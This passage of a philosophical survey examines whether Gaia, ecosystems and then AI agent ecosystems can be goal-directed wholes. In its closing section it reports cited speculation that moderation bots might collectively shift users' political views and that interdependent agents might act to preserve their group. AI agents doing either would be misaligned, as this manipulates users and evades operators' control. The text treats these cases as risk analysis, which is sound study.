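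How convincing this is depends on how unlikely regulation is, counted in letters guessed at random. In Tyrrell's simulation, one run in 69 succeeded, which is about the chance of guessing 1.3 letters correctly. Tyrrell's planets only had to keep a tolerable temperature, whereas Arthur has in mind many interlocking cycles. But Arthur's calculation rules out a biosphere assembled by chance from nothing, which the luck explanation does not require. Natural selection had already built the organisms that drive those cycles, so luck would only have to explain why their side effects combined so well.

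### A thermostat made of rock

Feedback does not have to involve life. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, some of which makes rainwater slightly acidic. The rain slowly dissolves silicate rocks, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in limestone. This process, silicate weathering, should run faster in a warmer climate, so a planet that warms would lose carbon dioxide faster and cool again.

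Suppose that weathering speeds up by 10 per cent with each degree of warming. If volcanoes begin to release 20 per cent more carbon dioxide, the planet will warm by about 2 °C and then settle at that higher temperature, because weathering will be removing the gas as fast as it arrives.

If plants double the rate of weathering at every temperature, the planet will cool by about 7 °C, but a 20 per cent increase in volcanic gas will still warm it by about 2 °C. The plants will have cooled the planet without making its climate any steadier. They would make it steadier only if their effect on weathering grew stronger as the planet warmed.

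According to Tyrrell, most researchers attribute the Earth's long habitability to feedbacks of this kind in the carbon and silicon cycles. The evidence for these feedbacks is mixed. Field studies suggest that weathering also depends heavily on how quickly fresh rock reaches the surface. Weathering does not seem to have slowed as the climate cooled over the past 66 million years. Some researchers credit the burial of organic carbon, rather than weathering, for the recovery from a sudden warming 56 million years ago. Others think the important weathering happens on islands or the sea floor.

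Earth's long habitability therefore cannot by itself show whether organisms regulate the climate. Stronger evidence would be a change that non-living feedbacks would not produce, such as regulation that improves as life evolves.

### Recycling and extinction

The intense recycling of elements clearly depends on life. *The emergence of metabolisms through Earth history and implications for biospheric evolution* (Moody, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus atoms pass through photosynthesizing organisms hundreds to thousands of times before leaving the biosphere. But this recycling has several possible explanations. In the Flask model, ordinary selection among microbes was enough to produce it. Lenton suggests that the recycling of some elements may be too intense for the entropic ratchet to explain, and that it could be an adaptation produced by selection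 at several levels.

To test whether the biosphere has become more stable, Lenton compares the record with a null model in which biospheres do not tend to become more stable. Under this model, upheavals that begin within the biosphere should be as common late in its history as early on. But since large fossils became common about 540 million years ago, background extinction (the ordinary loss of species between mass extinctions) has declined, diversity has risen, and swings in the carbon isotopes of limestone have become smaller. Lenton acknowledges that this period covers only about 13 per cent of the history of life and that its fossils come mostly from larger organisms.

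The order of the five largest mass extinctions also gives weak support to the prediction that internal upheavals become rarer. Researchers have linked the first two to the spread of land plants, and attribute the other three to volcanoes or a meteorite. But if the five had come in random order, the two internal ones would still have come first one time in ten.

The decline in background extinction also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that fragile lineages die out sooner than sturdy ones. In the earlier example, this lowered the average risk of extinction from 15 per cent per period to just over 10, although no lineage became safer and nothing regulated their surroundings. Observer selection may contribute too, since a catastrophe that killed most large animals a few million years ago would probably have left nobody to study it.

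### The slowing pace of new metabolisms

Genes provide evidence from before the age of large fossils. Moody and colleagues compared the genomes of 350 bacteria and 350 archaea, the other main group of single-celled organisms without a nucleus. They used a dated family tree to infer when microbes acquired the genes for each metabolic pathway, a series of chemical reactions such as the one that produces methane. Of the 381 pathways they counted in today's microbes, 303 were already in place 2.5 billion years ago, and the rest were added more slowly.

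Moody and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Entropic Gaia.** As the biosphere becomes harder to disrupt, major innovations should become rarer, as they did. But an early burst of innovation is common in evolution, and researchers have even seen one in the virus that causes COVID-19.
- **"It's the song, not the singer".** If cycles recruit organisms, genes for the same task should come together from different lineages. The genes for nitrogen fixation seem to have done so. Those for making methane and for photosynthesis that releases oxygen have mostly stayed within the same lineages.
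- **Chance.** If only two or three equally good versions of a cycle ever existed at once, each had a one in two or one in three chance of being the survivor. With odds like these, it is hard to rule out luck.

A limited supply of possible pathways could also produce the slowdown. If chemistry allowed 400 pathways, and microbes evolved a tenth of the remaining ones in each period, they would evolve 40 in the first period, 36 in the second and about 32 in the third. The slowdown would occur whether or not the biosphere was becoming more stable. Moody and colleagues think a decisive test may require simulations or the discovery of other biospheres.

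### When life made conditions worse

The best-known evidence against Gaia is the Great Oxidation, when oxygen built up in the air between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. The air had previously contained far more methane than oxygen. As oxygen rose, methane declined and the greenhouse effect weakened. According to Donoghue and colleagues, this may have contributed to the glaciations that reached low latitudes at about the same time. In the most severe of these, known as snowball Earth, ice covered most or all of the planet.

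The palaeontologist Peter Ward cited such episodes in 2009 in support of the Medea hypothesis, which holds that life tends to destroy the conditions it needs and is named after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children. Tyrrell's *On Gaia*, as Boyle summarizes it, argues more cautiously that evolutionary innovations have been at least as likely to harm life as to help it. Tyrrell adds that a slightly warmer Earth with more carbon dioxide would probably support more plant growth, so nothing seems to be keeping the planet at its best. This last point counts only against the claim that life optimizes its surroundings, because life could regulate them without optimizing them. For example, the Daisyworld with only black daisies regulates its temperature well while staying much too hot for comfort.

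Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, reply to Ward that upheavals are part of how Gaia arises, since they can lead to longer-lasting stable states. The aftermath of the Great Oxidation partly fits this. Donoghue and colleagues report the view that oxygen then stayed at about a tenth of its present level for well over a billion years, because rocks consumed oxygen faster when the air held more of it. *Oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere induced metabolic and ecologic transformations* likewise concludes that the carbon cycle probably reached a new balance.

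If, as this reply implies, both calm periods and upheavals are to be expected, only their timing can count for or against the theory. Snowball glaciations returned between 720 and 635 million years ago, more than a billion and a half years after the first ones. Lenton accepts that this suggests considerable instability at a late date, though it is unclear whether the cause came from within the biosphere. The record up to 635 million years ago therefore gives little support to the idea that stability grew steadily.

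Stability can also be bad for the organisms that come later. Donoghue and colleagues describe a model in which the earlier oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved, the longer the Great Oxidation took. The remains of these photosynthesizers locked phosphorus into sediments, and it could not weather out until the air contained oxygen. Without enough phosphorus, photosynthesis stayed too weak to supply that oxygen. In some runs the Great Oxidation never happened. This feedback suited microbes that oxygen would have poisoned, but it would have prevented the evolution of humans. If the model is right, we should expect to find ourselves on a planet where oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved late.

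### Early extinction in ExoGaia

Luck may matter most when life is new. In 2016 Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver proposed a "Gaian bottleneck", in which life must begin to regulate its planet quickly or die out. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres*, used the ExoGaia model to look for one. They simulated 900 planets and seeded each with microbes 100 times, usually while its atmosphere was still forming. Without life, more than 70 per cent of the planets would have become too hot to live on.

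When a planet cooled, the microbes grew more slowly and consumed less of the gases that trapped heat, so the planet warmed again. This feedback stabilized the temperature only while the planet was below the microbes' preferred temperature. Above it, warming killed microbes, the survivors consumed less gas, and the planet became hotter still.

The outcome depended heavily on the planet's lifeless chemistry. The table gives results for three groups of 100 planets, which differed in how likely any two gases were to be linked by a reaction that did not involve life:

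| Chance of a link between two gases | Life always failed early | Life always lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 planets | 1 planet |
| 50% | 39 planets | 31 planets |
| 90% | 12 planets | 77 planets |

More links created more loops that turned the microbes' waste back into food. On the remaining 11 planets in the last group, life either died out early or lasted to the end, as we would expect from a bottleneck. On planets with few links, extinctions came at random times, so a bottleneck is one of several possible histories.

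These numbers do not apply to real planets. Nicholson and colleagues chose gases that on average trapped heat, and left out silicate weathering and the brightening of stars so that any regulation had to come from the microbes. The model does show how luck and regulation could both matter, with luck deciding whether life survives its early period and feedback keeping it going afterwards. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* also allows that Earth may simply have been lucky to get through the bottleneck.

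### What other planets could show

Astronomers define a star's habitable zone as the range of distances at which a planet could have liquid water. They usually work out its limits from lifeless processes, including silicate weathering. As a star brightens, the zone moves outwards, so an ageing planet finds itself nearer the inner edge and eventually too close to the star. Lenton uses this to derive different predictions from the null model and from entropic Gaia:

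| | Null model | Entropic Gaia |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Most biospheres die young | The risk of extinction falls with age |
| Detectable biospheres | Rare | Much more common |
| Position | Spread evenly across the zone | More near the inner edge, and some closer to the star |

The number of biospheres would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often life begins. Tyrrell also expects most planets that look like Earth's twins to be uninhabitable, and a Gaian bottleneck would have much the same result. Oxygen-rich biospheres could also be rare because oxygen might build up more slowly, or never, on planets with a different starting composition, even if photosynthesis evolved early, as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out.

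A planet's position is a better test. If life usually took a long time to begin, inhabited planets would also cluster near the inner edge, but they would not lie beyond it. Finding life beyond the edge would be good evidence that organisms were keeping their planet cool, provided that astronomers had calculated the edge correctly. It would not show that the biosphere had grown more stable over time, since Daisyworld also stays habitable longer than a lifeless planet under a brightening sun, even though past collapses have no effect on how it responds. To test for growing stability, astronomers would need to compare the survival of young and old biospheres, and Lenton concedes that their ages are hard to establish.

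Boyle proposes a different test. If Gaia is a general feature of life, any lasting life on another planet should keep its surroundings far from chemical equilibrium on a planetary scale. A long-lived biosphere without this effect would count against the hypothesis. However, astronomers plan to detect life mainly by looking for such a disequilibrium, so they would tend to miss the biospheres that could count against it. A probe that found microbes on a world with an unremarkable atmosphere would be more informative.

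Lifeless planets matter just as much, because they are the closest comparison to an Earth whose organisms don't respond to change. If they stay temperate as their stars brighten, geological processes alone can regulate a planet's temperature. If they overheat where similar inhabited planets do not, life is probably making the difference. Astronomers can currently study the atmospheres of large gas planets around small, faint stars most easily, and are only beginning to examine those of rocky planets.

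## Whether an ecosystem is a whole with functions and goals

Finding that life keeps a planet temperate would not show that the planet is a whole with a goal. Something can have a goal of its own only if it is one thing, and ecologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether the organisms living together in a place make up one thing.

### Organism, assemblage or system

The American botanist Frederic Clements argued in 1916 that a plant community is a kind of organism. It grows from the first plants on bare ground, through shrubs, to the mature forest that suits the climate, and after a fire it regrows through similar stages, much as a body heals. Henry Gleason, another American botanist, held in 1926 that a community is only the set of plants that happen to grow in the same place. Seeds arrive by chance, and each species survives wherever conditions suit it.

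If the forest on a mountain's lower slopes is like an organism, most of its species should reach their upper limits at about the same height. If Gleason was right, each species should have its own limit. In the 1950s the ecologist Robert Whittaker surveyed mountain slopes in the United States and found mostly separate limits, which supports Gleason's account of how communities form. But species brought together by chance can still come to depend on one another, and Gleason's successors accept that they do.

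The British botanist Arthur Tansley rejected Clements's idea that a plant community is an organism. In 1935 he proposed the word "ecosystem" for the organisms in a place together with the soil, water, air and climate they interact with. He thought ecologists partly create these systems by isolating them in thought, because real ones overlap and contain one another. By Tansley's definition, Gaia is the largest ecosystem on Earth.

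### Where a lake or a forest ends

Where to draw the boundary of a lake ecosystem depends on what one wants to explain. The shoreline is a good boundary for counting fish, but explaining why the water has turned green may mean including every farm whose fertilizer drains into it. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, mention insects that leave lakes and streams for the land, where birds, amphibians and other insects eat them. To explain those birds' food supply, one has to treat the lake and its banks as one system. According to Clark (2025), in *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*, the ecologist Kurt Jax accepts that the physical and functional boundaries of a watershed can coincide but warns that this is rare.

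A forest has no clear edge, and it is also hard to say when one forest has ended and another has begun. In *Invasive Species and Natural Function in Ecology*, Lean gives the example of the dry eucalypt forests of New South Wales, which the state government divides into ten types. Spotted gum dominates one type and box gum another. If box gum slowly replaced spotted gum on a hillside, Lean thinks ecologists would have no agreed way to decide whether the old forest had changed or disappeared.

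Conservationists need a working standard for when an ecosystem has collapsed, and the Red List of Ecosystems supplies one. According to Newton's *Ecosystem Collapse and Recovery*, the Red List counts an ecosystem as collapsed when it has lost its defining features, can no longer sustain its characteristic native species, and has moved outside its natural range of variation. People can apply this standard consistently, but only after someone has decided which features define the ecosystem.

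Clark recommends a method that Lean proposed in 2018. The ecologist starts with a research question, picks the interactions that matter for it, and maps where the species involved live. If maps that start from several different species mark out the same area, the boundary is not just one researcher's choice. Such maps would often agree on a lake's boundary for its fish and plants, but not for its insects.

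### What the parts are for

Ecologists describe species as pollinators, decomposers or nitrogen fixers, as if each had a job in the ecosystem. Philosophers have offered four main accounts of what makes these descriptions true.

The selected-effects account applies the origin-based view of goals to parts, so a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. For a species to have a function in an ecosystem, selection would normally have to act on the ecosystem. Lean thinks something like this happens only in very close partnerships. For example, Darwin saw an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube about a foot long and predicted a moth with a tongue to match. Naturalists found the moth four decades later. Each species needs the other, so the pair may compete as a unit. Most relationships are one-sided, as when a tree needs a pollinator that can live without the tree.

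Morrow's *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions* describes how Roberta Millstein avoids this requirement. On Millstein's view, a blister beetle has the role of a parasite because the beetle and the bee it exploits evolved in response to each other. This explains the roles of closely matched species, but not those of species that met only recently.

The philosopaher Justin Garson extends the selected-effects account to selection by survival. To exclude cases like Van Valen's beach, he adds that members of the population must affect one another's prospects through their use of shared resources. Grains of sand don't do this, and Dussault and Bouchard point out that it is unclear whether ecosystems do. For example, ecosystems dominated by plants with internal vessels for water long ago displaced mats of microbes and lichens. If patches of the two kinds competed for ground, they may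 have met Garson's condition. If the new species moved in one at a time, there was no selection between ecosystems.

On Robert Cummins's causal-role account, a part's function is whatever it does that helps to explain some capacity of the whole, regardless of the part's history. In the 1960s the ecologist Robert Paine removed the starfish *Pisaster* from rock pools. Mussels, its preferred prey, multiplied and crowded out the other species. On this account, the starfish has the function of keeping the pools diverse if diversity is what the researcher wants to explain.

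In 2014 Nei Nunes-Neto and colleagues extended the organizational account to ecosystems. On this account, a whole and its parts maintain each other. Their example is a bromeliad, a tropical plant that holds a small pool of water. Spiders on the plant eat insects, and nitrogen from their meals drops into the pool and feeds the plant. The plant, in turn, gives the spiders somewhere to live.

Lean accepts the example but expects such loops to be rare in large ecosystems, where species constantly come and go. Defenders of the account reply that a system needs to produce only some of the conditions it depends on. They also cite a study by Olesen and colleagues (2007) of 51 networks of plants and pollinators. Twenty-nine of the networks divided into clusters, including every network with more than 150 species. The clusters averaged 32 species, and about 60 per cent of the links in these networks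 joined species in the same cluster. So ecosystems may contain fairly distinct wholes much larger than a bromeliad. But the account requires species to keep one another in existence, and species can interact often without doing so.

On the fourth account, which Dussault and Bouchard put forward in 2017, a part has a function if it makes the ecosystem more likely to persist than alternatives to that part would. The part need not have done this in the past, and the ecosystem need not maintain the part in return.

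### An invader, an understudy and lightning

These accounts differ on three cases. The first is the melaleuca, an Australian tree that has invaded the Florida Everglades. The second is what ecologists call a functionally dormant species, which does little now but could matter if conditions changed. The third is lightning, which turns some nitrogen gas into forms that plants can use.

| Account | Melaleuca drying out a marsh | Dormant seed carrier | Lightning fixing nitrogen |
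|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | No | No, if it has always been dormant | No |
| Causal role | Yes, in explaining the drier conditions | Yes, in explaining how the forest recovers | Yes |
| Organizational | Not in the marsh, but perhaps in what replaces it | Unsettled | No |
| Persistence | Not in the marsh, but perhaps in what replaces it | Yes | Yes |

The melaleuca uses so much water that it dries out the ground around it. It also promotes fires, which it survives better than its competitors. If these fires maintain the new woodland and the woodland keeps producing melaleucas, the tree could acquire a function in it under the organizational account.

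Morrow objects to the delay in assigning functions. In parts of North America that had no native earthworms, introduced worms eat the leaf litter and can eventually turn the forest into a different kind of ecosystem. On the organizational account, their eating seems to have no function until the new ecosystem has settled down, although they eat the litter throughout. A defender could answer that functions are always relative to a system, and that the worms' eating helps maintain one forest after destroying another. This answer is consistent, but it does not fit how ecologists talk, since they call the worms litter-eaters at every stage.

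One example of a dormant species is a fruit bat in Samoa, where many trees depend on birds and two species of fruit bat, known as flying foxes, to spread their seeds. Dussault and Bouchard describe how cyclones and fires damaged the forests in the early 1990s. One species of flying fox lost about 90 per cent of its population and the other less than 10 per cent. Species that had previously played a minor part in spreading seeds then took over much of that role.

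Suppose the more common bat had spread 900 of every 1,000 seeds and the rarer one 100. If each surviving bat carried as many seeds as before, the more common species would now spread 90 and the rarer one at least 90. The rarer bat's share would have risen from a tenth to at least half. Predicting whether a forest can survive the next cyclone therefore requires counting such species beforehand, which is the best argument for the persistence account. Defenders of the organizational account acknowledge that they have more work to do on this kind of variety.

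Lightning accounts for about 5 to 8 per cent of nitrogen fixation. Plants' need for nitrogen does not cause lightning, and no ecosystem maintains it, so on the organizational account it is only an outside condition. Fire can be different, because some plants make their surroundings more flammable and regrow well after burning. The vegetation therefore partly controls the fires that renew it. The same distinction applies to Gaia. Volcanoes supply carbon dioxide, which gives them a function on the causal-role account and perhaps on the persistence account, but not on the organizational account, because life does not maintain them.

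### Granting functions too freely

The usual objection to the causal-role account is that it counts too many effects as functions. Feral goats in Australia overgraze native plants, drive rock wallabies from their shelters and spread weeds in their dung. If a researcher wants to explain why the old ecosystem is breaking up, the account implies that contributing to the breakup is one of the goats' functions. Lean accepts this result because, on the causal-role account, calling an effect a function does not imply approval of it.

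Morrow would rather narrow the account, so that an activity counts as a function only if the species could perform it in every relevant state of the ecosystem. On this account, browsing is a function of deer because they can browse in any forest where they live, but overbrowsing is not, because they can do it only where they are numerous. Similarly, algae photosynthesize in clear and murky lakes alike, so photosynthesis is a function, but forming mats is not, because it happens only in lakes rich in nutrients. The narrower account fits ecologists' usage well. But ecologists decide which states are relevant, so their interests still affect which activities count as functions, as Morrow acknowledges.

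The persistence account rules out the goats' destructive effects more directly, but critics think it rules out too much. Morrow points out that many coral reefs are losing their ability to recover, yet biologists still assign roles to the species on them. Dussault and Bouchard could reply that a species can help a failing reef last longer. Lean's objection is harder to answer, because if no fact settles whether the forest on the hillside is still the same forest, there is also no fact about what helped it persist.

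Clark blames the demand for a sharp line between functions and everything else. Clark imagines three species living together on an island. After storms, a fourth species arrives from a neighbouring island, spreads seeds and helps the ecosystem recover, until the residents displace it again. Clark asks whether the visitor has a function there, and whether its relatives that never leave home have one too, since without them there would be no visitors. Drawing the boundary around both islands gives the visitor a function, but then a third island raises the same question. Clark concludes that the demand makes sense only if ecosystems have sharp edges, and that philosophers should judge an account by how well it helps people understand an ecosystem.

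This is sensible advice for ecologists, who can use different accounts for different purposes. It does not settle whether ecosystems have goals, because describing an ecosystem in terms of its functions can be useful even if it has no goals.

### Whose standards an ecosystem fails

A heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned, but it is less clear that an ecosystem can malfunction. When too many deer overbrowse a forest, each deer is still feeding normally, so if anything has gone wrong, it is with the forest as a whole.

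Drake (2026), in *Can Ecosystems Malfunction?*, argues that the standard for malfunction in an ecosystem is always a human one. Selection did not shape ecosystems as units, and they do not reproduce or have goals of their own, so they can malfunction only once people have adopted them for a purpose. If a town relies on a wetland to filter its water and the filtering fails, the wetland has malfunctioned, just as a machine would. Drake, an environmentalist, thinks arguments for conservation would be stronger if people admitted this. Cahen also denied that by-products give ecosystems interests, but left open the possibility that selection among communities does.

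Defenders of the organizational account disagree. They think a self-maintaining system sets its own standard, because its parts must work in certain ways for it to continue. But one place can often support more than one such system. In a clear lake, the plants and the clear water may maintain each other. If the lake turns green, floating algae shade out the plants, and without the plants the algae may remain. Each state then helps maintain itself, so self-maintenance gives no reason to call the clear lake healthy and the green one sick.

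Drake therefore seems right about most of what people call ecosystem breakdown. A self-maintaining ecosystem could fail by its own standard if it stopped maintaining itself altogether, but when it is replaced by another that lasts just as well, only someone who prefers the old one can say something went wrong.

### An organism that nothing selected

Meynell and Lopez return to something like Clements's view, but on the scale of the planet. They think critics of Gaia confused Darwinian individuals with organisms. A Darwinian individual belongs to a population on which natural selection can act. An organism, as they use the word, is a system whose different parts work together to maintain its structure, using energy and materials from outside, while its matter is replaced. Dawkins's argument about rival planets is relevant only to whether Earth is a Darwinian individual.

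To show that the two do not always go together, Meynell and Lopez use the example of the holobiont, an animal or plant plus its microbes, many of which do not come from its parents. People's gut microbes differ from one person to the next but do much the same jobs. Meynell and Lopez regard the holobiont as an organism, and good digestion as an adaptation of the whole. They suggest that Gaia's nutrient cycles may be adaptations in a similar way, though they think "function" in Gaia usually means a causal role.

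The example of people and their microbes shows that an organism need not be a single unit of selection. It gives less support to the idea that Gaia has adaptations. Human hosts belong to a population, and those who digested food well left more descendants, which helps to explain why people and their microbes work well together. Gaia has not gone through this kind of selection, because it does not belong to a population.

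Meynell and Lopez also propose that the Earth's history is a process of maturing, which would explain why it seems to have a direction. Biologists can recognize development in animals because many embryos pass through the same stages. But there is only one Gaia to observe, so nobody can tell whether a change in its history is a stage of development or an accident.

Lenton thinks comparing Gaia to an organism is misleading. Organisms constantly take in materials and get rid of waste, whereas very little matter enters or leaves Gaia compared with the amount that circulates within it. Margulis herself remarked that no organism eats its own waste, and although rabbits eat some of theirs, they could not live on it. Gaia's regulation is also looser than a body's. Lenton follows the philosopher Bruno Latour in treating Gaia as a thing of its own kind, whose stability and recycling may not need the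 sort of explanation biologists give for an eye.

How much these differences matter depends on the definition of an organism. Gaia takes in sunlight and has parts that depend on one another, so it fits the broad definition that Meynell and Lopez use. Some theorists also require a second layer of control that adjusts the first, as hormones and nerves adjust the activity of organs. Meynell and Lopez concede that Gaia may lack this, but note that plants and fungi are also loosely integrated.

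Meynell and Lopez agree with Lenton on the main point, since neither side thinks that Gaia must have competed with other Gaias. They hope that the word "organism" will encourage people to consider side effects across the whole planet. For example, cattle altered to produce less methane would still contribute to deforestation, though someone who thinks of Gaia only as a system could notice that too.

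### Applying the accounts of goal-directedness

An ecosystem's parts can have causal roles without the ecosystem having any goal. Whether it has one depends on which account of goal-directedness is correct:

| Account | Lake | Nutrient cycle | Gaia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and plasticity | Yes | Yes, if it re-forms after losing species | Yes, if the climate returns after disturbances |
| The same, with Nagel's independent variables | Only if organisms' responses help to clear it | Only if organisms' responses help to restore it | Only if organisms' responses help to steady it |
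| Benefit | Depends on whether a lake has interests | Doubtful, since a cycle is a pattern of activity | Depends on whether Gaia has interests |
| Origin | No | Perhaps, if selection acted on cycles | No, unless selection by survival can act on a single case |
| Organizational | Perhaps, if plants and clear water maintain each other | Perhaps, if the organisms at each step maintain the others | Perhaps, if life maintains the conditions that maintain it |
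| Field theory | Yes, to some degree | Unclear, since the cycle may be what directs the organisms | Doubtful, since Gaia surrounds and directs its parts |
| Agency of the whole (Watson) | Only if past experience has reorganized it | Only if past shortages changed how its organisms interact | Only if past upheavals changed how its parts interact |

The recovery account differs most from the origin-based account, because a lake satisfies the first but not the second. But even a marble in a bowl satisfies the recovery account, so it is more useful to compare the origin-based account with the organizational one. A nutrient cycle has the best chance of satisfying the origin-based account, because cycles have existed in several versions and some may have displaced others. However, a cycle can pass from one set of species to another, so it is the least like something that could have interests. Gaia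 has a clearer boundary than most lakes or forests, and its organisms help maintain many of the conditions they need, but it is not a member of any population. Cycles and close partnerships are therefore better candidates for having goals if goals require selection, while Gaia is a better candidate if self-maintenance is enough.

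## Whether AI ecosystems meet the same conditions

An AI ecosystem consists of many AI systems that affect one another through a shared environment and have no single controller. Most of its members are agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents working for different companies might buy from one another, edit the same documents and wait for the same computers. Engineers design each agent, but nobody designs the ecosystem as a whole, and the ecosystem has no rivals or offspring. Gaia's defenders faced the same difficulty in explaining how such a whole could be goal-directed. They gave three answers, each of which could apply here: feedback, survival among many variants, and change with memory in a single system.

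### What could play each part

Feedback needs only a shared quantity that agents both affect and respond to. When many agents buy computing time on one market, for example, their purchases raise the price, and the higher price leads some of them to postpone work.

Selection by survival needs variants that differ in how long they last. Agents vary, but conventions, shared tools and protocols (agreed formats for exchanging messages) are probably better candidates because they can outlast the agents that use them, much as a nutrient cycle can outlast the species in it. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conversable Complexity* that agents can also hand down their standing instructions, memory files and settings, and that edits to these can act as mutations. In Spore.fun, one of the projects they describe, agents can produce descendants that inherit part of their settings.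 This is reproduction, so ordinary natural selection can explain the results.

A single ecosystem could also become more stable if something preserved its earlier gains through upheavals. Najarro and colleagues describe agents that keep their identity, memories and routines in text files. The agents can edit these files, which the software repeatedly feeds back to the model, so their behaviour can change while the model stays the same. To meet Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection, the files' contents would have to vary at random and keep enough of their earlier gains.

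Suppose agents add one useful instruction a day to a shared file, and each instruction has a 5 per cent chance per day of disappearing when someone rewrites the file. The file will level off at about 20 useful instructions. If the daily chance is 50 per cent, it will level off at about two. If the developers wipe the file whenever they install a new model, the agents start again from nothing each time.

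Random variation is the condition that fits agents least well. An agent that rewrites a file because the last version failed is trying to solve a problem, so its edits aren't random with respect to that problem. They may still be random with respect to the whole ecosystem if the problem has nothing to do with the ecosystem's stability.

| Route | On a planet | Among AI systems | What would block it |
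|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Temperature, gases | Prices, waiting times | Late responses, or responses that add to the change |
| Selection by survival | Lineages, nutrient cycles | Conventions, protocols, tools | Too little variation |
| Change with memory | Dormant microbes, shared genes | Stored memories, shared files | Wiping or rewriting files too often |

### A queue that nobody manages

A small invented example shows how little feedback requires. One hundred agents send jobs to a computing service that handles 1,000 an hour. Each agent sends 20 − *w* jobs an hour, where *w* is the current wait in minutes. The wait stops changing when jobs arrive as fast as the service handles them:

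100 × (20 − *w*) = 1,000

so *w* is 10 minutes. To find out what the agents' response contributes, one can disable it by making every agent send 10 jobs an hour whatever the wait:

| Change | Agents respond to the wait | Agents always send 10 jobs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 extra jobs arrive at once | Rises to 16 minutes, then returns to 10 | Rises to 16 minutes and stays there |
| Capacity halves | Settles at 15 minutes | Grows by an hour every hour |
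| 20 agents join | Settles at about 11.7 minutes | Grows by 12 minutes every hour |

The agents' response clearly matters, but whether it regulates the wait depends on the range chosen. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes homeostasis as keeping a system within a viable region. After either lasting change, the agents keep the wait within a region of anything under 20 minutes, but not within one of 9 to 11 minutes. The wait settles at a new level, like the water in the bath. But the agents' response, unlike the pressure of deeper water, can be disconnected from the quantity it corrects. The queue is therefore weakly regulated, more so than a balance of flows but less so than a room with a thermostat.

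A rule that depends only on the current wait cannot fully restore the wait to its earlier level. With capacity halved, the agents must send half as many jobs, and under this rule they do so only while the wait stays at 15 minutes. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the general result from control theory, the internal model principle, which says that perfect regulation against a given class of disturbances requires the controller to contain a working copy of whatever generates them. For a lasting change of fixed size, the copy can be very simple. It must keep adjusting for as long as the wait is wrong and then hold its new value.

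Changes in the number of agents could hold the wait steady. Suppose owners start more agents whenever the wait is under 10 minutes and retire some whenever it is over 10. If capacity halves, the number of agents falls until 50 remain, each sending 10 jobs an hour, and the wait returns to exactly 10 minutes. In Daisyworld, changes in the areas of black and white daisies hold the patches' temperatures steady in the same way. Ten minutes is the wait at which another agent stops being worth its cost, so nobody has to choose it as a target.

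Feedback can fail here, as it can in Daisyworld. If the original 100 agents act on figures more than about 16 minutes old, they keep correcting a queue that has already changed, and the wait swings up and down instead of settling.

On an origin-based account, the queue has no goal if each agent sends fewer jobs for its own reasons, such as finding a quicker service elsewhere. The steady wait is then a by-product. If an engineer gave every agent a rule to send fewer jobs in order to keep the queue short, keeping it short would be a goal, even though the agents would behave the same way.

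### Goals that no member has

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) discusses whether a group of AI systems could acquire a goal that none of its members has. It lists "emergent agency" as one of seven factors that make groups of agents risky, and divides it into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. A termite colony has an emergent capability because it can build a mound, which no termite can do alone. Supposing that the colony aims to build a mound may also help to predict its behaviour, although this would be a poor way to predict what a single termite does. Hammond and colleagues use this test, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and ascribe a goal to a group only when doing so helps to predict the group's behaviour.

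Hammond and colleagues give the example of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot only filters unwanted content or tries to increase users' activity, but together the bots might systematically shift users' political views. They also suggest that agents that come to rely on one another might preserve the group to help them finish their tasks. They describe all this as quite speculative, and when they wrote, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

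The bots' steady push in one political direction is not enough to show that they collectively have a goal, because it could be a by-product of filtering. One test would be to shift users' views the other way and see whether the bots' combined effect changed to bring them back. If the effect stayed the same, knowing its direction would be enough to predict it, and attributing a goal to the bots would not improve the prediction.

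In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) state the predictive test mathematically. They start with a detailed model of the members and ask whether a simpler model, in which the group is a single agent pursuing some goal, gives the same results when someone intervenes on the system. They apply this to a common type of learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair can validly be described as a single agent maximizing the reward.

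Jørgensen and colleagues also require a non-trivial agent to change how it acts when the workings of its surroundings change. Without this requirement, even a marble could count as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome, because anything maximizes a quantity that never changes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members all follow fixed rules cannot be a non-trivial agent. One condition is that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's choices depend.

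The hundred agents in the queue follow a fixed rule. They send fewer jobs when the wait is long, but they would use the same formula even if long waits began to mean something else, so by this standard they do not form an agent. A thermostat with a fixed setting does not count as one either. The standard is stricter than most accounts of goal-directedness, and applying it to AI ecosystems means looking for members that revise their rules in response to one another. Many AI agents do this, so the result does not rule out collective agency among them.

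A group can fit the single-agent description to varying degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that pollution would not change, this reduced the error by 89 per cent when each country adopted the median vote, and by 95 per cent under a more elaborate scheme called VCG. It increased the error by 9 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. Whether the citizens formed something like an agent therefore depended on the rules for combining their preferences.

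### Processes that outlast their participants

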